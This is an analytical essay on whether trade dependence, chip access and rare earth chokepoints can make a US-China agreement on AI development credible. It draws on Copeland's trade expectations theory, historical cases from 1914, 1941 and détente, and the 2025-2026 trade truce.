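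Announcing a lower cost brings a better settlement but makes war more likely. Let U and C be the percentages of consumption that the United States and China would each lose through a war's economic effects. Let η (eta) measure how much the leaders' private information can vary. The chance of a settlement is then

((U + C) / η)²,

up to a maximum of 1, and the average American concession is (U − C) / 2. A larger combined loss makes peace more likely, and the country with more to lose pays for it. This partly answers the objection that trade only changes the terms of a settlement. When leaders have private information, a larger combined loss also leaves more room for an agreement despite their bluffing.

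Mayer and colleagues imagine a conventional war between the United States and China that cuts each country's output by 13 percent and makes trade between them much more expensive. They estimate that the potential American loss peaked in 2014 at 14.4 percent of consumption. Trade disruption accounted for about 1.3 percentage points of that, and damage to production for most of the rest. In the mid-1990s China had more to lose, and its concessions to keep the peace were worth about 0.2 percent of American consumption. The concessions shrank as the United States came to depend more on Chinese goods and had effectively disappeared by 2015.

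The model can then estimate what happens if the United States reduces its dependence on China. Raising the cost of Chinese exports to the United States by 25 percent cuts those exports to about a third of their earlier level. The chance of settling a dispute falls by about 3 percentage points because both countries have less to lose. The concessions hardly change because China's potential loss falls along with America's. In the podcast *The Safety Paradox*, Phillips and Méjean (2026) discuss a similar estimate, that a 20-point rise in American tariffs raises the probability of war by 2 percent.

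These figures depend on the value assumed for η, which nobody can observe. Mayer and colleagues choose the value that makes a settlement only just certain in 2018, so any fall in the combined loss makes war possible. By their formula, the chance of a settlement falls from 100 to 97 percent if the combined loss shrinks by 1.5 percent. If that loss had started 2 percent above the level needed to make a settlement certain, the same decoupling would not have changed the chance of war.

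They also test less peaceful starting points. If the initial chance of a settlement is 70 percent or lower, some decoupling can leave the United States better off, because war is then likely enough that reducing its cost matters more. The direction of the effect on peace is therefore more certain than its size, and whether decoupling is wise depends on how dangerous the relationship already is.

The 1.3 points that come from trade may be the most useful number for an AI agreement. About nine-tenths of the loss that discourages war in this model comes from other sources, mainly the destruction war causes, and a penalty for breaking an AI agreement would include none of that destruction. The trade loss is still large compared with any developer's exposure. American households spent roughly $12 trillion in 2014, and 1.3 percent of that is about $150 billion, more than eight times what Meta earned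 from Chinese advertisers in 2024.

In another version of the model, the two countries fight over a prize, and the one with the stronger military is more likely to win it. Greater strength does not change the chance of war, but it brings a larger concession in peacetime. If advanced AI made one state much stronger, trade might still help prevent a war while the stronger state demanded new terms. The old agreement would then not survive, which is one form of the power shift problem.

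### Shared production and trade between enemies

Christensen argues that cross-border production restrains governments more than ordinary trade does. A shop can often find another shirt supplier, but a factory that needs specialised parts from three countries may have to stop if one of them closes its border. He believes such production is a major reason East Asia has had no war between states since China invaded Vietnam in 1979. In 1993 the political scientist Aaron Friedberg described the region as "ripe for rivalry", partly because its economies had few ties with each other. Those ties then grew quickly, and the war many people feared did not happen.

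Christensen admits that it is hard to prove what would have happened without economic integration. The peace began before most of the integration, and he also credits regional institutions and military deterrence. Economic ties have not ended serious fighting in the region. Thailand and Cambodia, which trade across a shared border, fought for five days in July 2025.

His evidence from Taiwan is more specific. Beijing has been angry with Taiwan's government since 2016 and often uses economic pressure, but it has mostly restricted goods such as fruit and soft drinks. About 70 percent of Taiwan's exports to the mainland are electronics and telecommunications products, which mainland factories need. Beijing has left this trade alone to avoid hurting its own industry, even though Taiwan depends much more on the mainland than the reverse. This suggests that Beijing would also hesitate to cut off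 such goods as a penalty for a broken agreement.

Grinberg (2026), in *The paradox of wartime commerce*, argues that war need not end this trade. Russia sold Britain raw materials during the Crimean War, and Britain allowed exports of machine guns to its enemies at the start of the First World War. India sold steel, iron and coal to Pakistan during their war in 1965. Russian gas flowed through Ukrainian pipelines for nearly three years after the 2022 invasion. In Grinberg's view, governments at war try to keep the trade that most helps their own economy and stop the trade that most helps the enemy's armed forces. A government that expects to keep much of its trade has less to lose by fighting.

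Countries at war may keep trading with each other and still lose a great deal of trade. Glick and Taylor, in *Collateral Damage*, studied wars since 1870 and found large, lasting losses. Martin and colleagues estimate a loss of 22 to 38 percent, which would leave most trade in place. These results suggest that the loss described by commercial peace theory is real, but that the theory exaggerates it when it assumes trade will stop. *Come sail your ships around me* (2026) adds that the global shipping industry helps countries get around disruptions, which may further weaken trade as a deterrent to war.

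By Grinberg's argument, a government at war would probably stop exporting advanced chips early, because they have obvious military uses, but might let advertising on a social network continue. A threat to cut off chips is therefore more believable than a threat to cut off advertising. But if governments are reluctant to give up ordinary trade even with an enemy in wartime, they may be even more reluctant to give it up over a missed inspection.

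### Why a broken agreement is different from a war

War damages trade even if no official orders a penalty, because insurers refuse to cover ships, buyers look for safer suppliers and factories close. In this respect trade is like the hostage in Raub's simple game, which the party that posted it automatically loses after a breach. A secret training run does not in itself cause such losses. The other government has to discover it and then decide to impose a loss that may also hurt itself. Even a strong effect of trade on war would therefore be weak evidence about the chances of detection and punishment, p and q, on which an AI agreement depends.

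Records of military disputes also leave out broken promises that did not lead to fighting. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, then secretly violated it with a large weapons programme, but never went to war with the United States over the breach. A study of trade and war counts the absence of war as peace, even when governments break their agreements. It would do the same if the United States and China both broke an AI agreement but did not fight.

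Losing a few firms' property also hurts fewer people than losing national trade. When a country loses trade, prices rise for most households and many industries lose customers at once, so its government can hardly ignore the damage or compensate everyone. It could more easily compensate one company for losing a factory in China, which would reduce the political pressure to keep the agreement. But a host state may be more willing to close one factory than to cut off all trade. National trade statistics do not show which of these differences matters more, because they do not separate the losses of a few influential firms from everyone else's.

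## What history shows about expected trade

Most statistical studies of trade and war measure the trade that two countries already have. But a government deciding whether to break a promise should care more about the trade it expects to have later. If trade is about to end anyway, even a large current volume is a poor reason to keep the promise. Copeland (1996) built trade expectations theory on this point in *Economic Interdependence and War*, and later tested it on two centuries of conflict between great powers in a book with the same title.

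### How dependence can lead to peace or to war

Commercial peace theorists stress what a country gains from trade. Realists, who explain world politics mainly by states' fears for their security, stress the harm a country suffers when a foreign supplier cuts it off, and they expect dependent states to use force to secure what they need. Copeland measures a country's dependence by adding the gain and the harm together.

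He illustrates this with an example in his reply to three reviewers of the book, in McAllister, Fordham and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (2016). A country that trades with nobody has an economy worth 100. Trade lets it specialise, which raises the figure to 110. If its partner then stops trading, the economy falls to 85, because the country has organised its industries around materials and markets it no longer has. Its dependence is the difference between 110 and 85, which is 25.

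The country's leaders weigh these two outcomes by how likely each seems. If they see a 60 percent chance that trade will continue, they expect 0.6 × 110 + 0.4 × 85, which is 100, the same as if the country had never traded. Below 60 percent, the expected value of trade is negative, even if trade is booming today. The leaders then compare what they expect from peace with what they could get by force.

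The table compares this country with a less dependent one, whose economy would be 102 with trade and 98 if trade were cut off. A war to seize markets and materials is assumed to leave either country with 92. The figures for the second country and for the war are invented, not Copeland's.

| Chance that trade continues | Peace, highly dependent country | Peace, less dependent country | War, either country |
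|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 107.5 | 101.6 | 92 |
| 50% | 97.5 | 100 | 92 |
| 20% | 90 | 98.8 | 92 |

The highly dependent country has more to lose by fighting when both countries are confident about trade, but it is the only one that prefers war when both are pessimistic. That would be a preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later.

Leaders' expectations also depend on what the other side does. A dependent state may build a navy to protect its trade, and its partner may see the navy as a threat and restrict trade, which confirms the first state's fears. Copeland calls this a trade-security spiral. He argues that leaders usually see the danger and act moderately to keep trade open. Hu Ran (2021), in *贸易预期与大国冲突前景*, a Chinese review of Copeland's book, lists six outside pressures that can start the spiral anyway, including a partner's fear of the dependent state's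 economic growth and a partner's legislature that blocks its own government's trade policy.

Benjamin Fordham, one of the three reviewers, thinks the theory is closer to commercial peace theory than Copeland admits. The trade a country loses by fighting is always future trade, so in his view expected trade is simply a better measure of the same loss. Copeland replies that this leaves out the harm of being cut off from trade, the fall from 100 to 85. Both agree that a hostage's value depends on how long its owner expects to keep it, which is the most important point for hostages.

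### What an uncertain market is worth

Another invented example shows how much that expectation matters. A market earns a country 10 a year, starting now. The government values each year's income at 0.9 of the previous year's. Access survives from one year to the next with chance r, and once lost it never returns. The market is then worth 10 now, 10 × 0.9r next year, 10 × (0.9r)² the year after, and so on, which adds up to

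10 / (1 − 0.9r).

| Chance that access survives each year (r) | Value of the market today |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 69 |
| 0.8 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 18 |

A company's accounts would show sales of 10 in every row. But suppose the government could gain 40 by breaking an agreement, as in the earlier trust game, and knew that a breach would end access at once. The threat would deter it only if r were above about 0.83, so it would work at 0.95 but not at 0.8. The chance of losing access in a given year despite good behaviour is 1 − r. This is the risk of arbitrary seizure, and because it recurs every year, even a modest risk soon adds up.

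Copeland assumes that leaders value the future as much as the present. Without the 0.9 discount, the market would be worth 200 at r = 0.95 and 20 at r = 0.5, so far-sighted leaders react even more strongly to doubts about access. Patrick Shea, another of the reviewers, finds Copeland's assumption troubling and adds that a country that loses its trade can gradually rebuild the industries it gave up and return to 100. Copeland answers that getting back to 100 in five years does little good if rivals have reached 115 or 130 by then.

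### Copeland's forty case periods

For the book, Copeland divided great-power crises and wars from 1790 to 1991 into 40 periods, each including the build-up to a conflict or the end of a long rivalry. He used diplomatic records to judge what leaders expected and why they acted. He concluded that economic interdependence had a moderate to strong influence in 30 of the 40.

| Theory | Periods it helps explain, of the 30 | Share of the 30 | Share of all 40 |
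|---|---|---|---|
| Trade expectations theory | 26 | 87% | 65% |
| Economic realism: dependence itself leads to aggression | 11 | 37% | 28% |
| Commercial peace theory | 3 | 10% | 7% |

The numbers add up to more than 30 because Copeland sometimes credits two theories with explaining the same period. By Hu's count, trade expectations theory strongly explains 14 periods on its own and explains 9 others at least as well as economic realism does.

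These percentages are weak evidence of how often falling expectations lead to war, because they leave out the times when expectations fell and war did not follow. Fordham objects that Copeland's sample omits quiet relationships, such as that between Britain and the United States after 1896. Gartzke (2017) similarly argues in *Theoretical and Methodological Reflections on Economic Interdependence and War* that trade may stop some countries from becoming rivals at all, and that a study of rivals will miss these successes. Copeland's low score for commercial peace theory may therefore be partly a result of the cases he chose.

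Fordham also doubts that one scholar could master the archives for 40 periods, and notes that the book covers some in a few sentences. Copeland says he kept those short because historians agree that commerce had little to do with them. The count is best read as one expert's judgement that trade fears appear often in the records of great-power conflict, and it is less informative than the individual cases.

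### Germany before 1914

In 1913 Europe's great powers traded more with each other than ever before, and a year later they were at war. Copeland argues that this happened because German leaders expected the trade to shrink. In his account, they believed from about 1900 that rival powers were shutting Germany out of markets and raw materials, or preparing to, and they went to war to secure access before Germany fell behind.

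The documents can be read in other ways. In September 1914 Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg's office drew up a list of war aims that included a central European customs union and a French iron ore field. That fits Copeland's account, but the list came more than a month after the war began, so it may show what officials hoped to gain rather than why they started the war. The historian Fritz Fischer also blamed Germany, but traced its aggression to instability at home. Scholars still disagree about the war's origins more than a century later, as an H-Diplo/ISSF forum to which Copeland contributed shows.

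Critics also question whether Germany had much reason for pessimism. Drawing on Jack Snyder's review essay *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, Hu points out that Britain was Germany's largest trading partner and did not restrict German trade. Germany's surplus with Britain was growing. If German leaders feared exclusion, it was in large part because of their own provocations.

Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Trading on Preconceptions*, argue that 1914 is a poor test of whether trade prevents war. Britain, France, Germany and Russia had settled most of their crises peacefully since 1871, while crises among Europe's less connected states often led to war. The fighting in 1914 began between two of these less connected states, Austria-Hungary and Serbia, and alliances drew in the others. In 1913, Germany accounted for 45 percent of Russia's trade, while Russia accounted for only 13 percent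 of Germany's. Russia was the more dependent, so Copeland's case has to rest on German fears about access to the wider world. Mulligan and Levy, in *Rethinking Power Politics in an Interdependent World, 1871–1914*, argue that growing interdependence helped to keep the peace but also created conditions that made a general war more likely after 1911.

According to *Germany in World War I*, German planners assumed that Britain would cut Germany off from world trade for as long as a war lasted. Germany could avoid this by not fighting, so it was a reason to keep the peace, unlike a cut-off that was coming anyway. It failed to deter them partly because they expected a short war and thought that stocks of food and raw materials would last until the end. A penalty for breaking an AI agreement would be weak for the same reason if the government expected to recover its access within months.

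### Japan from 1930 to 1941

Japan in the 1920s limited its navy by treaty and traded heavily with the United States. In 1930, after the Great Depression began, Congress passed the Smoot–Hawley Act, which raised tariffs on imports from every country. In *How a Trade War With China Could Become a Hot War* (2025), an episode of Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast, Copeland says that Japan lost two-thirds of its trade within 18 months and blames the tariffs. This probably overstates their effect, since the Depression also cut demand for Japanese goods. But Japan's leaders could reasonably conclude that the world's richest markets were closing, and in September 1931 the Japanese army seized Manchuria.

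*When Trade Leads to War* (Copeland, 2022) describes the spiral that followed. France, Britain and the United States were retreating into closed trading areas, so Japan tried to control its trade with its neighbours by force. Its expansion gave Britain and the United States new reasons to restrict exports to Japan. In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, and Washington, together with Britain and the Dutch, froze Japan's assets and cut off its oil. Copeland estimates that Japan's economic power was then declining by about 20 percent a year.

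By Copeland's reading of the records, Japan's government tried three rounds of negotiation with Washington in 1941 and offered major concessions. It moved decisively towards war only in late November, when it had given up hope of recovering its oil supply. He finds that the emperor and his civilian and military leaders accepted war as the lesser of two evils, although they thought victory unlikely.

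Shea argues that if leaders act on expectations, Japan should have attacked before the oil embargo instead of waiting, and that once the embargo began, the theory had little left to explain. Copeland answers that expectations still mattered after the embargo because Japan hoped to reverse it.

Fordham and Hu raise a harder objection, that assassinations and other pressures had removed moderates from Japanese politics and left leaders who would rather fight a probably hopeless war than give up their country's status as a great power. Hu suspects that militarist ideology explains more than trade expectations do. Copeland replies that the leaders still disagreed about war in 1941, and that those who wanted a deal prevailed during all three rounds. Both explanations may be partly right, since the embargo explains why Japan felt it had to choose between retreat and war that year, and ideology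 helps explain why it refused to retreat.

Japan's offers suggest that a holder keeps some influence after it takes a hostage, as long as the other side believes it can get the hostage back. Once Japan gave up that hope, it had little to gain economically from continued peace with the United States. A severe penalty for one breach may leave nothing to discourage the next if the penalty is complete and seems permanent.

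Roosevelt had a reason not to restore Japan's oil supply. Copeland argues that Japan would have used the oil to attack the Soviet Union, which was already fighting for survival against Germany. Richard Maass, the third reviewer, notes that the talks failed because Japan would not commit to leaving the Soviet Union alone. AI chips present the same difficulty. If Washington restored China's access to them in return for a promise to limit AI, it would also give China the means to break that promise.

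### Détente and the Jackson–Vanik amendment

During détente, the easing of Cold War tension in the early 1970s, American and Soviet leaders tried using the prospect of trade as a guarantee of cooperation. The two countries traded very little, so the Soviet Union had little trade to lose. But in October 1972, President Nixon's government signed an agreement that promised Soviet goods the same low tariffs as most countries' goods. Copeland argues that Soviet leaders cooperated from 1971 to 1973, and again in the late 1980s, because they saw such signs of future trade. If he is right, expected trade can restrain a state even when current trade is small.

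The promise needed Congress's approval. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed to withhold the lower tariffs, along with government credit, from communist countries that prevented their citizens from emigrating. Their main concern was Soviet Jews. Their amendment became law in January 1975 as part of the Trade Act of 1974, and Congress also set a low ceiling on loans to the Soviet Union. Moscow rejected the 1972 trade agreement within days. Jewish emigration, which had reached about 35,000 people in 1973, fell to about 13,000 in 1975.

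In Copeland's account, the fight in Congress destroyed Soviet hopes of trade and led to a new round of the Cold War. The dates only partly support this. The first agreement to limit strategic weapons came in May 1972, five months before the trade agreement, and Soviet leaders signed the Helsinki accords on European security in August 1975, after they rejected the trade terms. Soviet involvement in African wars and the military build-up on both sides did much to end détente, and trade with America might not have prevented either. Losing hope of trade probably weakened cooperation, but there is less reason to think it ended it.

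The case shows how a government can lose control of a reward it offered. Nixon's government offered trade to encourage Soviet moderation abroad, and Congress then made that trade depend on Soviet emigration policy. In Moscow's view, the United States had changed the terms after the deal. A president who promised Chinese companies access to American chips in return for limits on AI would face the same danger, since Congress could block the sales over human rights or Taiwan.

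Fordham sees episodes like this as evidence that domestic politics belongs in any theory of trade and war. Copeland accepts that American politics mattered here, but insists that Soviet leaders were reacting to something outside their own country. On either view, the reliability of a holder's promise to return a hostage depends on the holder's political system.

### Whether expectations cause hostility or follow from it

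Nobody can measure what leaders expect the way customs officials measure trade. Copeland concedes this, noting that most of the leaders he studies are dead and that sitting leaders would refuse interviews. He relies mainly on documents and uses tariffs as a rough guide. Hu objects that Copeland usually classes leaders only as optimistic or pessimistic, with no fixed rule for how pessimistic they must be before they turn to force. A historian who already knows that a war broke out can easily find pessimistic remarks in the documents.

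Reverse causation is a problem here, as it is in the statistical studies. Gartzke points to Washington's efforts to keep Western merchants from trading with its rival, the Soviet Union. Leaders who plan a war will also expect to lose trade, so their pessimism about trade may be a result of their plans. Germany before 1914 and Japan after 1931 could both fit this explanation, since each had given other powers reason to restrict its trade.

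The most useful evidence comes from changes in trade policy that had little to do with the dependent state's conduct. Congress passed the Smoot–Hawley tariffs to protect American producers, not to punish Japan, and Japan became more aggressive soon afterwards. The same tariffs also hurt Canada, but Canada did not invade another country. Falling expectations of trade seem to make a dependent state more dangerous mainly when it already has strong reasons to use force and an army able to do so.

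Gartzke also sees a problem that better measurement would not solve. If both governments correctly foresee that trade will make one of them stronger, that government will be content to wait, but its rival will want to restrict the trade. American officials who expect chip sales to help China catch up in AI therefore have a reason to stop the sales, and each step they take makes China less confident of the next shipment.

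### Ties that both governments plan to cut

In August 2022, Copeland compared China's need for Taiwanese chips with Japan's need for oil in 1941. He advised Washington to assure Beijing that the chips would continue to arrive, even if the US withheld the machines that make them. That October, the US government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, wherever the chips were made.

American policy since then has been restrictive and hard to predict. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for stricter enforcement of chip export controls and new controls on parts for chipmaking machines. The administration had stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then agreed in July to let them resume. In December it said it would allow sales of a more powerful chip, the H200. These reversals let Chinese developers buy more chips than before, but also showed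 them how quickly they could lose access, which is a reason to assume a low r.

China was trying to reduce its dependence on foreign chips before the controls began. Copeland told Odd Lots that Xi Jinping had aimed to make the country largely self-sufficient in chips by 2025, but that it still bought 70 to 75 percent of them abroad. In October 2025 the Communist Party's proposals for the next five-year plan called for "extraordinary measures" to make breakthroughs in important technologies, including chips. The missed 2025 target suggests that a country can remain dependent despite a plan to become self-sufficient. But the controls have given Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy domestic chips even when foreign ones are better.

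The United States and its partners are also trying to protect themselves. In November 2026, nine governments agreed to identify and safeguard AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). They would still have to find other suppliers. If they do, China will be less able to threaten them by cutting off supplies, such as the rare earths it restricted in 2025.

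Developing substitutes for imports weakens a hostage even while the imports continue. Suppose Chinese chips improve fast enough to make foreign ones 20 percent less valuable to China each year. At r = 0.95, access in the earlier example would be worth about 32 instead of 69. That is less than the 40 the government could gain by cheating, so the threat to end access would no longer deter it. Even if an American assurance raised r to 1, access would be worth only about 36.

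A fixed end date for the trade would cause a different problem. If access were certain until then and worth 10 a year, five remaining years would be worth 41 today and four would be worth 34. A government that could gain 40 by cheating would keep its promise while it had at least five years of access left, and then break it. The other government could make the same calculation, and might refuse to sign an agreement it expected to collapse before that date.

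Self-reliance may still make war less likely. In the two-country comparison above, the less dependent country never preferred to fight, however pessimistic it became. If China no longer needed Taiwan's factories, it would have one less reason to seize them. But it would also have less reason to spare them and less to lose by breaking an AI agreement. A policy that reduces the danger of a desperate attack can therefore also remove what makes such an agreement credible.

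In July 2025, Copeland supported continued limits on advanced technology but thought peace would hold if China remained confident about trade as a whole. He took the tariff truce of May 2025 as a sign that Washington had learned from history. Confidence in trade as a whole may be enough to discourage a war that would endanger all of it. But a safety agreement backed by chips needs confidence in the chip trade in particular, and both governments are working hardest to reduce their dependence on that trade.

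Such an agreement could still work for a few years, while Chinese developers need foreign chips they can't yet replace, provided Washington doesn't tighten its controls whenever China's technology improves.

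## How governments have used economic ties as leverage

Governments often use a partner's dependence to get what they want, whether or not the partner has broken a promise. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman explained that every sovereign state can stop trade at its own border, so a partner that would suffer from a stoppage has a reason to please it, even without a threat.

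When two states trade, the one that would suffer less from losing the trade has the advantage. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, while Bulgaria made up less than 2 percent of Germany's. Germany strengthened its hold on southeastern Europe by paying farmers there more than the world price, so they had no equally good customer elsewhere. Hirschman thought such influence was greatest where the partner gained a lot from the trade, would find it slow and painful to replace, and had powerful people at home who profited from it. The same conditions make a firm's exposure a strong hostage, so it is easy to mistake leverage for a hostage.

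### How a hub lets a state watch others or cut them off

Hirschman's account concerns pairs of trading partners, so it doesn't explain how the United States could help cut Iran off from most of the world's banks in 2012, when the two countries hardly traded. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman offered an explanation in their 2019 article "Weaponized Interdependence".

Farrell and Newman start with how networks grow. A bank sending payment instructions abroad joins the system that most other banks already use, which makes that system more attractive to the next bank. Most of the world's banks now use SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative. A state with power over such a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money.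 In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks after American legislators threatened it with sanctions and the European Union ordered it to act.

To use a hub on its territory as leverage, a state needs legal authority over the companies that run it, and agencies with the staff, information and powers to give orders that those companies will follow. Farrell and Newman contrast SWIFT with the internet, where American agencies could collect a great deal of traffic but had much less power under domestic law to make American internet companies shut other countries out.

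Farrell later described how Washington applied the same method to chips. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. The first Trump administration used the rule against the Chinese company Huawei, and the Biden administration extended it to Russia and to China's supply of advanced AI chips. In 2021 the Commerce Department also asked chipmakers for details of their inventories and customers, and hinted that it would compel them to provide them if they refused.

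A hub could therefore help a state enforce an AI agreement by raising two chances in the hostage inequality, that of detecting a breach (p) and that of punishing it (q). But in Farrell and Newman's theory, a state doesn't have to wait for a breach before using a hub against others. They also predicted that targeted states would isolate themselves or find hubs of their own to use in return.

### The exchange from April 2025 to December 2026

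China's leverage came from rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in electric cars, smartphones, missiles and radar. *Divide and Rule*, a briefing for the monitoring group Global Trade Alert (Evenett, 2026), puts China's share at 70 percent of mining, 90 percent of separation and processing, and 93 percent of magnet making. Shipments to Japan stalled in 2010 during a dispute over a detained fishing captain, but the restrictions were so informal that some observers doubted they existed. By 2025 China had export laws and a licensing office that could apply them openly.

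On 2 April 2025 Trump announced new tariffs on most countries' goods. Two days later China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them. Some manufacturers had only about a week's stock of magnets. Evenett reports that Suzuki suspended production of one model in Japan and that Indian carmakers reduced output. In May the United States and China agreed to lower their tariffs for 90 days.

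The two governments soon accused each other of breaking that truce. Washington complained that China was slow to issue licences, and in late May it stopped sales of chip-design software to Chinese companies. Beijing complained about American warnings against using Huawei's AI chips. The two sides reached a new understanding in London in June, and Washington lifted the software ban in July. CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access* predicted that the arrangement would probably be temporary.

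On 29 September the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones, which would have added thousands of Chinese firms. On 9 October China announced controls on five more rare earths and on the technology for processing them. Foreign factories would also need Beijing's approval to export magnets in which Chinese heavy rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. Evenett cites one reading of the rules under which even an American processor made in the United States for an American laboratory could have needed Chinese permission. Trump threatened a further tariff of 100 percent.

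Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and suspended the newest measures for a year. The table lists the main terms given in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), a US account that focuses on China's concessions.

| Subject | What the United States conceded | What China conceded |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Suspended the rule on companies owned by blacklisted firms | Suspended the October controls and promised general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite |
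| Tariffs | Cut its fentanyl-related tariffs by 10 percentage points and kept its higher reciprocal tariffs on hold | Suspended the retaliatory tariffs it had announced since March 2025 |
| Shipping | Suspended its measures against Chinese shipping and shipbuilding | Agreed to remove its retaliation against those measures |
| Other matters | None listed | Promised to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year from 2026 to 2028, restrict fentanyl chemicals and end investigations of American chip companies |

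The White House said that China would "effectively eliminate" its controls on critical minerals. China suspended the October rules but kept the April licensing system for the first seven elements, including two needed for the strongest magnets. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, the White House said only that China would address shortages of certain rare earths. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China's rare earth export controls show little sign of easing* interprets the change in wording as tacit acceptance that the licensing system would stay.

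Smaller measures continued during the truce. *US-China rare earth clash 2.0* (Seth, 2026) reports that in June 2026 China added ten American companies to its export control list and restricted 46 from government procurement. On 23 September Bessent announced that the two governments would extend the truce by two months, to 10 January 2027. He said China was buying the promised soybeans but falling short on other farm goods, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). After the September summit, the White House said the two sides were working to return rare earth shipments to "appropriate levels", the Associated Press reported.

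China put its side of the trade truce extension into effect on 9 November. By then American courts had ruled Trump's emergency tariffs invalid, so Washington had lost the legal authority behind part of its leverage. Washington planned to replace them under another trade law, Section 301. According to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026), Beijing warned that it would adjust its own tariffs in response.

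The United States and China had not agreed to extend their truce beyond 10 January when US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer discussed it on 20 November. He wanted China to ship more rare earths, and faster, before Washington would consider another extension, according to EconoTimes' *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension* (2026). Four days later, China extended until 27 January a separate pause on its 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

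### What China shipped during the truce

Evenett compared China's exports from November 2025 to April 2026 with the average for the same six months in the previous four years. China exported more magnets worldwide than in any of those years, but fewer to the United States, with which it had made the deal.

| Destination | Chinese magnet exports by weight, compared with the earlier average |
|---|---|
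| World | 25% higher |
| Japan | 50% higher |
| European Union | 36% higher |
| South Korea | 29% higher |
| Southeast Asia (ASEAN) | 22% higher |
| United Kingdom | 4% lower |
| United States | 9% lower |

Other estimates of the American shortfall are larger because they cover different periods. Magnet shipments to the United States in the year to April 2026 were 22 percent lower than in the previous year, based on figures in the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Chinese Customs Data Reveal Deeper US Dependence on Chinese Rare Earths*. Shipments in the first part of 2026 were 20 percent below the 2022 to 2024 average, according to Semafor's *Chinese magnet shipments to US fall despite trade truce* (2026).

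Shortages of some raw materials were much worse. CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* reports that China sent the United States 333 tons of yttrium in the eight months before the April 2025 controls and 17 tons in the eight months after, a fall of about 95 percent. Aircraft engine makers use yttrium in coatings that keep parts from melting, and some makers began to ration it. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* reports that gallium reached a record $1,850 per kilogram outside China in April 2026, more than three times its price at the start of 2025, while the price inside China held steady.

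It is hard to tell from these figures whether China broke its promise, because it promised to grant licences, not to export a particular amount. Exports can fall because officials refuse applications, but also because buyers have stockpiled or found other suppliers. Evenett had no data on refused licences, and he warns that shipments of rare earth metals vary so much from month to month that a single month with none proves little. He thinks the shortfall in exports to the United States may be a delayed punishment for starting the trade war. If so, China was withholding goods over conduct that the truce was supposed to have settled.

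### Restraint or repeated demands?

On a hopeful reading, each government held something that the other badly needed, and both backed down. The American blacklist rule and China's October controls have stayed suspended for more than a year. Brad Setser, in CFR's *Weaponizing Interdependence*, writes that Washington rolled back tariffs and narrowed some proposed export restrictions because China resisted. CSIS, which wants Washington to have a freer hand, complains that rare earth controls have repeatedly restrained American use of tariffs, sanctions and blacklists, which is good evidence that the threat worked.

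China had also put pressure on Washington by halting purchases of American crops, and Setser argues that it counted on farm states to press for a softer line. Because the year of restraint has several possible causes, we can't tell how much the rare earth threat contributed. China withheld materials in April 2025 and Washington withheld design software in May, so each had already hurt the other before they agreed to stop. In a successful exchange of hostages, neither side would have to hurt the other.

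On a less hopeful reading, the threat's success encouraged more threats. The German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi Summit* expected Beijing to conclude that it had gained by escalating, and to use the same leverage again if necessary. Each deadline also gives both governments another chance to make demands, and the talks have grown well beyond chips and minerals. The Busan talks covered fentanyl, port fees, soybeans and the ownership of TikTok in the United States, and the September 2026 summit added Chinese purchases of American coal.

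The United States and China are also trying to reduce their economic dependence on each other, and The Wire China (2025) described both governments as rushing to do so within weeks of the Busan meeting. By CSIS's count, the Trump administration has committed more than $7.3 billion to rare earth projects. The Pentagon became the largest shareholder in the American miner MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price of $110 per kilogram for its main product for ten years. CSIS concludes that China's controls "backfired" because they led other countries to cooperate on supplies that bypass China.

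That verdict may be premature. American output of rare earths met only a third of American demand in 2025, and 71 percent of imports came from China. Japan began looking for other suppliers after the 2010 dispute and still buys 60 percent of its rare earths from China, according to Quartz's *There's a fragile trade war truce*. If the United States does no better, China will keep much of its leverage through the 2030s. A government can therefore benefit from a policy for years even if the policy prompts an expensive search for substitutes.

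The two readings are more compatible than they first appear. In 2025 and 2026, mutual chokepoints limited the two governments' use of other economic weapons, though this restraint had growing drawbacks. The episode is therefore evidence that states respond to threats against supplies they need, but weaker evidence that such threats can make a government keep a promise about something else.

### Do chokepoints give as much power as they seem to?

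Some scholars doubt that dominating a market gives a state much lasting power, because using that power mostly drives customers to find alternatives. The political scientist Eugene Gholz made this case about rare earths in a 2014 report for the Council on Foreign Relations. Prices soared after the 2010 dispute but fell again within a few years, as manufacturers learned to use less of the materials, smugglers got around China's export limits, and mines opened or expanded in other countries.

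Setser is sceptical about finance as leverage, although Farrell and Newman found some of their clearest examples there. Western governments froze Russia's reserves and cut off its access to new international lending in 2022, but Russia could keep fighting because it still had buyers for its oil. China holds a large stock of American government bonds, yet it chose minerals rather than bonds to pressure Trump. Setser also points out that China funds its own industry from domestic savings, so it has little to fear from losing access to American lenders.

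Farrell himself suspected that future technologies were much harder to control than supporters of America's chip strategy thought. In *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, published in Programmable Mutter, he describes that strategy as built on the belief that whoever reached AGI first would win and that control of chips would decide who did. An agreement secured by chip supplies would depend on that same control.

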